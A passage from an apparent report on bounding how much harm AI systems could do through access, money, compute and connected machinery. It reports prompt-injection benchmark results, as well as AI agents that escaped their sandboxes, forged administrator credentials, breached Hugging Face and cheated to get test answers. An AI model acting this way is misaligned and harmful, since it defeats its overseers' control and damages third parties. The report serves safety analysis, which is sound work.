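| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row shows the limits of the approach. The attacks that still succeed are single actions that the agent is allowed to take, so a gateway that checks permissions does not block them. Muruaga also ran 99 delegation chains with two to eight links, and all of them behaved as the theory predicts.

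The protection reduced the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points with strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga describes the results as observed rates, not worst cases.

The guarantees depend on an attacker being unable to compromise the gateway or the systems that hold its rules and keys, forge its signatures, or operate across separate sessions. Muruaga tested a theft that read a document in one session and sent it in another, and the gateway let it through, as expected.

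It makes sense to put so much trust in the gateway because, as Shi and colleagues prove, no general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. They consider an agent that simulates another program and deletes protected files only if that program stops. Anyone who could tell whether the agent was safe could also tell whether the program stops, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program.

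Shi and colleagues conclude that fixed permissions can't govern such agents, which goes further than the proof supports. A gateway only has to refuse a forbidden action when an agent attempts it, not predict whether the agent will. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the gateway, so the inspector has to know whether an agent could break it.

### What OpenAI's agents reached

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, write that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI can run without supervision because its sandbox "guarantees bounded damage". A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can affect. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped from other sandboxes at OpenAI.

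According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents were looking for the answers to their test and, in doing so, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

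| | What the agents had | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | no contact in most settings | a shared message board |
| Internet | no general access, only an internal service for installing software | sites of their choice |
| OpenAI's systems | sandboxes and the software service | administrator access to the service and to a research cluster, as well as cloud secrets |
| Modal, a cloud company | nothing | control of the sandbox of one customer's application |
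| Hugging Face | nothing | dozens of servers, administrator-level access across several clusters, and credentials for databases, code and messaging |

The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who later dealt with a related outage did not know how significant that use was.

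The agents did little damage compared with the access they had. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also overloaded OpenAI's software service until it stopped working. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records no theft of customer data. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed other training.

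The release fraction in the chemical engineer's formula was low because the agents were trying to get test answers. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Agents with the same administrator rights and a different aim could have deleted or altered anything those rights covered, so a calculation of maximum severity must still use a release fraction of 1.

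The incident shows that all three of Muruaga's assumptions can fail in practice, though not that the gateway would have failed, since OpenAI wasn't using it. The agents took over a service that was supposed to help contain them, obtained its signing key and forged administrator credentials. They also worked across sessions that should have been separate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

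A permission graph of OpenAI's systems would also have omitted part of the route. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet. OpenAI had not granted these credentials and had no reason to list them. An agent with internet access can also reach whatever other people have failed to protect.

Like OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen an agent misbehave during testing, and it has published an incident report on what the agent did in a routine cybersecurity test. AISI has also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that other people install, so the harm can spread to computers that the attacker never connects to.

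### The same network with a stronger model

How far an agent gets from a given starting point depends on its skill. AISI measures this on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 it reported results for a small, weakly defended network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts.

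Small improvements in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing a 32-step route. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 97% per step, it would complete them about 38% of the time, and at 99.5%, about 85% of the time.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

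The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. The error shows that even granted access is easy to miscount, since the people who made it had built the network and controlled every account on it.

Real targets can be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Nevertheless, in August, before it released Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Britain's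 National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

An inspector who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network contained the model, but the same network did not contain GPT-6 Astra. A measurement of reachable access therefore applies only to the model tested, and the operator has to repeat it after every model upgrade, even if no permissions have changed.

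Tests like these can also show only that a system is reachable, not that it is out of reach. A successful test therefore adds an arrow to the graph, but a failed one doesn't justify removing an arrow. If a model failed all 12 of its independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. It might also do better with more time or with help from other agents.

### When access limits severity

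Granted access can limit the severity of an accident if the controls that enforce it sit outside the model, the model cannot defeat them, and nobody widens the access during the accident. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might persuade people to widen it. Each granted resource also needs a maximum loss. A person can estimate one for a database, but it is much harder for the right to send email to anyone, because the harm depends on what the recipients do next. If these conditions are met, granted access passes the closure and separation tests, and the operator can measure it from a list of permissions.

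If the model might get past the controls, only reachable access can provide a ceiling. Let G be the granted resources and M the model:

Reach(G, M) = everything M can get to by starting from G

A more capable model can follow every arrow that a weaker one can, and probably some others, so Reach(G, M) grows with capability even when G stays the same. In 2025, Stix and colleagues listed the possibility of AI systems getting around access restrictions as a longer-term challenge, and OpenAI's agents got around such restrictions the following summer.

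The distinction between affordances and permissions suggests a way to set a ceiling without knowing how capable the model is. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet, but they had the affordance because they were connected to a service that could use it. A cautious inspector would therefore ignore permissions and count everything the system is connected to, directly or through other machines. This gives a useful figure for a laboratory computer with no network connection. For a system with even an indirect link to the internet, the count includes a large part of the world's computers and is too high to be useful.

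Removing a connection is therefore a stronger measure than denying permission to use it. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that cannot reach a software service can install only what its operator copied in beforehand. OpenAI's response to the incident includes more isolated sandboxes and tighter restrictions on internet access.

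## Money the system controls

Money that an agent can spend is easier to assess as a hazard inventory than servers or databases, because its quantity and the owner's loss are in the same unit and nobody has to estimate the harm per dollar. If an agent can spend only from a prepaid card with $2,000 on it, the quantity Q is $2,000, the harm per dollar k is 1, and the owner can't lose more than $2,000 through the agent's purchases. For most systems, the main difficulty is deciding which money to count.

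### Three amounts

The *balance held* is the money in the accounts and wallets that the system can spend from. The *committable sum* is the most that the system can oblige its owner to pay, so it also includes credit, borrowed money and pending orders. It resembles what banks call exposure at default, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) recasts as an agent's blast radius. *Reachable money* belongs to other people, but the system could take it by getting into their accounts or exploiting a flaw in their software.

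With leverage, or trading with borrowed money, an agent can commit much more than its balance. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and its broker lets it buy $10,000 of shares. A 10% fall in the price wipes out the balance. If the price falls 25% before anyone can sell, the loss is $2,500 and the account's owner owes the broker $1,500.

Short selling can do more damage. Here the agent borrows shares, sells them for $10,000, and has to buy them back later to return them. If the price triples, buying them back costs $30,000, so the agent loses $20,000. For an agent that holds both kinds of position,

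maximum loss = V_long + g × V_short

where V_long is the value of the shares it bought, V_short the value of those it sold short, and g the largest proportional rise in price before it can buy them back. A tripling means g = 2. An account limit can cap both values, but g depends on the market and has no maximum.

| Amount | How to measure it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Balance held | account statements, public blockchain balances | accounts and wallets that nobody has declared |
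| Committable sum | credit agreements, account limits, position reports | unfilled orders, future losses on short sales |
| Reachable money | security tests, public balances of vulnerable programs | undiscovered flaws, balances in private accounts |

Blockchain balances are unusually easy to check because anyone can look up how much an address holds. The blockchain doesn't show who controls an address, though, so an inspector can verify the balance of a declared wallet but can't rule out undeclared ones.

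### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but it could send orders to the exchanges without anyone's approval. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, settled its case against Knight with an *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). According to the order, the fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller orders and sends them out.

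The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so on the eighth server that setting started the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

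Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net purchases, in 80 stocks | about $3.5 billion |
| Net short sales, in 74 stocks | about $3.15 billion |
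| Loss | more than $460 million |
| Cash on 30 June 2012 | $364.8 million |
| Shareholders' equity on 30 June 2012 | $1,497 million |
| Limit on the account that collected the positions | $2 million |

The cash and equity figures come from Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012). Knight's cash balance would not have limited the loss, which was about $95 million more than the cash it held a month earlier. Its equity (assets minus debts) was larger than the loss, but included assets that a firm can't quickly spend, such as $344 million of goodwill, the premium Knight had paid for other companies. The firm admitted that the event had "severely impacted our capital base", in a passage quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Knight issued $400 million of new preferred shares five days after the accident.

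Only the committable sum could have bounded the loss. If the shares Knight had sold short no more than doubled in price, g is 1 and the formula gives a maximum of $6.65 billion, about 14 times the actual loss. But no inspector could have found that figure in July, because Knight had no firm-wide limit that would stop orders automatically. It had position limits for some trading groups, but those did not count unfilled orders.

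The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the account within about a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions but not limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router's software had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

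Knight should already have had an automatic limit, because an SEC rule in force since 2011 requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset capital thresholds. The rule legally caps how much money can be committed, but the cap works only if software checks each order before it goes out.

Knight's loss also doesn't measure the harm to everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Unlike the value of a building destroyed in an explosion, much of the money Knight lost went to other people, those on the other side of its trades, so society as a whole probably lost less than $460 million.

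### Wallets and spending mandates

Companies began giving AI agents their own means of payment in 2025 and 2026. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, points out that existing payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout. These systems offer little support for giving an agent a limited right to spend.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply this. A user signs a *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets the user either approve each purchase or approve limits and leave. In the second case, the agent signs the final purchase itself, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against the limits. This check must use conventional software rather than a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user approves the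 mandate can't depend on a language model either.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits. These are the ones that matter most for an inventory:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Amount range | the size of one payment |
| Recurrence | how often the agent can reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times |
| Budget | total spending under the mandate |
| Allowed payees | who can receive the money |
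| Execution date | when the agent can pay |

In one example, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at a single merchant, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent spends $199, and the most the user could have lost is $200. A mandate that allows up to $200 a month for twelve months caps the total at $2,400. But the number of uses and the budget are both optional. If neither is set, a mandate that the agent can reuse on demand limits each payment but not the total.

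To enforce a budget, someone must also keep a running total of spending. A mandate can allow several payment methods, and if different companies process them, each may see only part of the spending. The protocol doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, so it doesn't address the risk that ten sub-agents could each spend the whole remaining budget.

Cloudflare Wallets, which the internet company Cloudflare announced in August 2026, has the same gap between single payments and totals. The product is meant to give agents a balance in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), along with spending controls. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that these controls apply to single payments and not to sequences of them. An agent limited to $50 per payment could spend $54,000 a day by paying the full amount every 80 seconds.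 A smaller balance would stop it sooner, unless the owner had set the wallet to refill automatically.

Other products separate the agent's money from its owner's. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the financial technology company Mercury gives agents their own payment cards so that they don't have to use a person's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card number, so they can't use the number elsewhere.

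For now, ChatGPT Wallet's users have to approve every purchase, so in principle an agent can't commit any money on its own. That will probably change. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that Walmart plans to let customers set spending limits for agents, which would reduce the sum an agent can commit. Cross also reports that several large American banks are blocking unauthorised agents from moving customers' funds, which reduces the money that other people's agents can reach.

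A spending limit doesn't ensure that the purchases are good. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit and every seller delivers, so it isn't clear who should bear the loss. Wagman wants mandates to record what the user is trying to achieve, with conditions such as never buying anything non-refundable without asking. Such mandates would make bad purchases rarer, but the family could still lose up to $5,000 directly.

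### Money in other people's programs

Reachable money is usually hard to measure because it depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, are a partial exception because their code and balances are often public. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, one such application, and took more than $120 million.

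Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much money AI agents could take from smart contracts. They did the project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS. They ran every attack on simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money moved.

| Contracts | Total taken in simulation |
|---|---|
| 405 that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 | $550.1 million |
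| those exploited after the models' training data ended | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 |

The largest total is about 150,000 times the smallest. The tests differed in the number of models and attempts, and in the largest test the models may have seen descriptions of the real attacks in training. But Xiao and colleagues found that the proceeds of an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and that more complex attacks were not noticeably more profitable. The agent is therefore the trigger, like the match, and the contract's balance is the charge, like the forest.

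An inspector who looked only at the agent's own wallet would therefore miss most of what the agent could take. The study doesn't show how little money an agent would need to start with, because each simulated agent began with a million tokens of the blockchain's currency, far more than most thieves have. The results are also little evidence of what current models could take, since the newest model tested is about a year old.

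### The owner's loss and everyone else's

The five tests give different answers depending on whose loss the inspector wants to limit.

| Amount, and the harm to limit | Necessity | Closure | Capped conversion | Separation | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance, owner's direct loss | yes | yes, without refills | yes | yes | yes |
| Committable sum, owner's direct loss | yes | only with limits that software enforces | not for short sales | yes | from the owner's records |
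| Reachable money, theft from others | yes | no, as people keep depositing | yes | yes | rarely |
| Prepaid balance, all harm to others | no | no | no | no | yes |

A prepaid balance passes all five tests as a limit on the owner's direct loss, as long as the agent has no route to the owner's other accounts. It is one of the few true bounds available for an AI system, and it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The bound covers only the money spent, so if the agent's purchases injure someone, a court could order the owner to pay far more than the balance in compensation.

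For harm to other people, the same balance is measurable but fails every other test. It fails the necessity test because an agent can delete a hospital's records without spending anything. It fails the capped conversion test because spending and harm have no fixed ratio. An agent could start a wildfire in a dry forest with a one-dollar box of matches. It could also spend a million dollars on office furniture and harm only its owner.

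Closure fails because an agent can earn money as well as spend it. In the test on recent smart contracts, OpenAI's GPT-5 took $3,694 at a computing cost of $3,476, a return of about 6%. If an agent could repeat that on fresh contracts and reinvest the proceeds, its balance would double in twelve rounds, but the study doesn't show that it could keep finding new flaws at that rate. Earnings give the agent more to spend on things that could hurt others, though the owner still can't directly lose more than they put in.

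### What a million dollars runs for a week

Money fails the separation test because it can buy the other inventories. The amount of compute it can buy is the easiest to calculate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, renting an H100, a type of Nvidia processor, cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, renting one processor for a 168-hour week costs about $460.

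The number of copies of a model that a sum M can run for a week is

N = c × M / (168 × p)

where p is the hourly price of a processor and c the number of copies each one supports. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about eight copies per processor at 50 tokens a second. A million dollars rents 2,172 processors for the week, which gives about 17,400 instances, each working on its own task. The other rows below change one assumption at a time.

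| Assumption | Copies that $1 million runs for a week |
|---|---|
| $2.74 an hour, eight copies per processor | 17,400 |
| advertised price of $3.53 an hour | 13,500 |
| utilisation falls from 85% to 35% when generating text | 7,200 |
| each copy reads nine tokens for every one it writes | 1,700 |

The number of copies a system could pay for also depends on the model. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, measured the Kolibri model at 1,884.8 tokens a second, enough for about 38 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Even at the highest hourly price on Mills's list, $3.62, a million dollars would pay for about 62,000 copies for a week.

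Much smaller sums could matter too. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a population of agents could sustain itself once it passed 463 agents. Renting enough processors for 463 copies of Llama would cost about $27,000 a week. So an inspector who finds fifty agents with control of $27,000 shouldn't treat fifty as the limit on the population's size.

Money can buy access as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest test network had a median cost of $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 5,950 attempts at that price. A system can also use money to pay people to do what software can't, such as sign a lease or collect a delivery.

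The calculation overstates what very large sums can buy. It implies that Knight's cash would rent about 790,000 processors for a week, but an order of that size would push up the price long before anyone could fill it. For ordinary sums, the most practical control is a list of allowed payees. An agent that can pay only one stationery shop can't rent a processor directly, whatever its balance. The list has to exclude sellers of gift cards and anything else the agent could easily exchange for money, or the agent could get around the restriction.

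## Connected physical equipment

An AI system with money can hire people and equipment to do physical work, but it can also act directly if someone has connected it to machinery. It moves the machinery through *actuators*, devices that turn a signal into a physical effect, such as motors, valves and switches. AI researchers often use the word more broadly. In the textbook definition that Osogami quotes, an agent acts "through actuators", and an action can be anything from uttering a word to moving a robotic arm. Limiting the word to hardware is more useful for a hazard inventory because an inspector can count hardware on site.

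### Devices, delivered energy and stored hazards

An inspector could count the devices a system can command, measure the energy those devices can deliver, or measure the stored energy and material they can release. Delivered energy is power multiplied by running time, so a 50-watt motor that runs for 20 seconds delivers 1,000 joules, or one kilojoule. The three measures can rank the same equipment in different orders, as these illustrative figures show.

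| Equipment | Devices | Energy delivered | What it can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised blinds in an office block | 1,000 | 300 kJ to close them all | nothing |
| Robotaxi | 1 | 230 kJ to reach 50 km/h | 324,000 kJ in a full battery |
| Valve on a chlorine tank | 1 | 1 kJ to open it | 50 tonnes of chlorine |

The blinds rank first on the first two measures, although they are plainly the least dangerous, and last on the third. The number of devices also depends on what the inspector counts as one device, since a robotaxi has separate actuators for steering, braking and driving. The third measure matters most for severity because the harm usually comes from the stock that a device releases, not from the device itself.

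### A valve and the tank behind it

Suppose an AI system controls the outlet valve of the chlorine tank in the table. The motor needs about as much energy to open the valve as a match holds. The amount that escapes depends on other things:

q = the smaller of Q and F × t

Here Q is the amount in the tank, F the flow through the open valve and t the time until someone closes it. At 10 kilograms a second, 18 tonnes escape in half an hour, and the tank is empty after 83 minutes. Losing the whole tank would kill about 15 people at Marshall's average of about 0.3 deaths per tonne, or about 1,500 at the rate of the Ypres gas attack.

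The tank's contents are in effect part of the software's hazard inventory. If the software also runs a pump that can refill the tank from a second one of the same size, the inventory is 100 tonnes. For a system that runs the whole plant, the inventory is everything on the site. An inspector should count each tank once, however many valves lead out of it, and look for settings that are dangerous only in combination, such as adding catalyst without more cooling water.

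A tank holds the same amount of chlorine whether a person or an AI system operates it, but the switch to AI may change how often the valve opens by mistake. Safety engineers usually work on the frequency of such mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers who take severity as fixed limit risk by making failures less frequent. For critical computer systems, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish this, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for AI, and would surround the AI with simpler, conventionally engineered guards.

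One of the simplest guards is a steel plate with a small hole in it, bolted into the pipe. If it reduces the flow to one kilogram a second, only 1.8 tonnes escape in half an hour, and no software can make the hole bigger. The maximum release is still 50 tonnes, because staff might not come, but they have almost 14 hours to close the valve before the tank is empty.

Guards are harder to build for vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise the other vehicles on the road. A speed limiter doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to detect its surroundings.

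### The energy of a robotaxi fleet

A moving car carries some of its hazard with it, as kinetic energy:

E = ½ × m × v²

A loaded electric car weighing about 2,400 kg and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has about 230,000 joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as in 50 grams of TNT.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The company also reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The table gives the fleet's kinetic energy if every car were moving at once, with the equivalent mass of TNT in brackets.

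| Cars | All at 50 km/h | All at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 MJ (50 g) | 0.93 MJ (200 g) |
| 4,000 | 930 MJ (200 kg) | 3,700 MJ (810 kg) |
| 8,000 | 1,900 MJ (400 kg) | 7,400 MJ (1.6 tonnes) |
| 20,000 | 4,600 MJ (1 tonne) | 18,500 MJ (4 tonnes) |

The cars don't all have the same mass. About 300 of them are a newer model, the Ojai, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The difference in mass matters less than speed, because a car that is 10% heavier has 10% more kinetic energy at the same speed, while doubling a car's speed quadruples its kinetic energy.

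Today's whole fleet, travelling at 50 km/h, has 1/2,500 of the energy of the Beirut explosion. This comparison understates the danger, because the fleet's energy is spread over 4,000 places and a car needs very little of it to kill a pedestrian. For explosives too, the cube-root law implies that 4,000 small charges set off far apart would damage about 16 times as much area as one charge of the same total mass.

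Kinetic energy also fails the closure test. After a collision, a car that can still drive can use its 100-kilowatt motor to get back to 50 km/h in under three seconds. Its battery can hold 1,400 times the car's kinetic energy at that speed. The batteries of 4,000 cars would together store about as much energy as 280 tonnes of TNT, and that figure excludes the energy the battery materials can release by burning.

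For a fleet, counting the people at risk is more informative. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If a ride lasts 15 minutes, an average of about 530 cars are carrying passengers at any moment, with more at busy times. Cars without passengers, which account for nearly half the miles driven, can also hit people.

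### How many vehicles one fault can affect

In July 2015 security researchers showed they could remotely control a car's systems through a flaw in its radio. *Investigation* (2015), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million Jeep, Dodge, Ram and Chrysler vehicles with the same kind of radio. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) warned that an attacker might control physical functions of the vehicle. That risk didn't depend on the car's software being intelligent. The demonstration didn't establish that anyone could control all 1.4 million vehicles at once.

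Faults in driving software can be just as widespread. NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, works in poor visibility. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) puts the number of cars covered at 3.2 million, and E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports the harm so far. The Waymo figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (both 2026).

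| Case | Vehicles covered | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler, 2015: outsiders could take control | about 1.4 million | a public demonstration, no crashes |
| Tesla, March 2026: poor visibility (investigation, not a recall) | 3.2 million | nine incidents, two injuries, one death |
| Waymo, May 2026: cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | one empty car in floodwater |
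| Waymo, July 2026: cars might drive at speed into motorway roadworks | 3,871 | at least 13 |

Only a tiny share of the vehicles did anything wrong, because most of these faults show up only in particular conditions. But those conditions can affect many cars at once. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In July the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). A large fire could affect every Zoox car in the district.

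A lost connection can affect even more cars. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Phoenix's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, and by September Baidu had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily (2026).

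The robotaxis that caused the collisions in Wuhan were standing still, so the energy came from the cars that ran into them. Because this was a failure of separation, even a perfect count of the fleet's kinetic energy would not give an upper limit on the harm. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months in response. A draft national standard would require cars to cope with a lost connection using their own systems.

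A company can use software updates to change every car from a single point. On 20 April, the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 cars could drive. Software repairs take longer. The roadworks fix reached all the affected cars in two weeks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034*, an earlier release that made collisions with gates and chains less likely reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024, seven weeks after its release date.

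Over-the-air updates can also deliver faults. Quartz (2026) reported that one version of Tesla's software delayed the rear-view camera image in 218,868 cars. Tesla sent out the repair over the air too. An inspector should therefore treat the computer that sends out updates as connected to every vehicle that accepts them.

### Finding the records

To measure this inventory, an inspector needs to know what equipment exists, what can command it, and how much each device can do or release. These facts are usually in separate records.

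| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset register | each device and what it operates | plant or fleet operator | rented or privately owned equipment |
| Control-system map | which computers can command which devices | operator's engineers and suppliers | maintenance links, update servers |
| Device specifications | maximum speed, force, power and flow | manufacturer | changes made after installation |
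| Stock ledger | what each device could release | operator, and the safety authority for large sites | material next door |

The control-system map should show all the equipment an AI system could affect, including equipment it has no official permission to control. For example, an AI system that can't open a valve directly may still be able to change the settings of a program that can.

For each device, the inspector should also ask whether hardware or software sets the limit. Waymo restricted motorway driving in May while it looked for the cause of the roadworks incidents, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June. If the restriction had kept the cars to 50 km/h instead of 100, it would have cut each car's kinetic energy to a quarter. But software set the limit, so a software change could remove it. To be safe, the inspector should assume that a car physically able to reach 200 km/h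 can have 3.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, 16 times the figure at 50 km/h.

Waymo owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs, so it can count the affected vehicles exactly. Outsiders have less information because Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Recall reports give exact numbers, but each covers only the vehicles with a particular fault. The July report, for example, leaves out cars that can't use motorways without a driver.

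When equipment is privately owned, there may be nobody with complete information about it. Fiat Chrysler knew which models had the faulty radio, but a year after the recall it had been unable to reach 8,943 owners, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). The mobile phone company could see the cars' connections to its network, and it closed the long-range route into them.

If records are good, the stock that an AI system's connected equipment can release limits the severity of an accident about as well as tonnage does at a chemical plant. It is just as hard to put an upper limit on the harm that each unit of stock can cause. The stock also limits only the harm that the system does through that equipment.

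### Systems with no actuators

A system with no actuators may still be able to cause physical harm by getting people to act for it. An agent with a browser and a payment card could book a demolition crew and give it the wrong address, or cancel a clinic's oxygen delivery. A system that can only write text could tell a nurse the wrong dose. Connected equipment therefore fails the necessity test, because physical harm doesn't require it.

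Osogami argues that AI systems already affect the physical world by shaping what people do, and gives three examples. Lawyers submitted a court filing that cited fake cases from ChatGPT. A professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT generated false claims that it had written their papers. A woman lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated photos and news articles to convince her that she was dating an actor. People acted on AI output in all three cases, but nobody was physically injured, and in the last one people ran the fraud and used AI as a tool.

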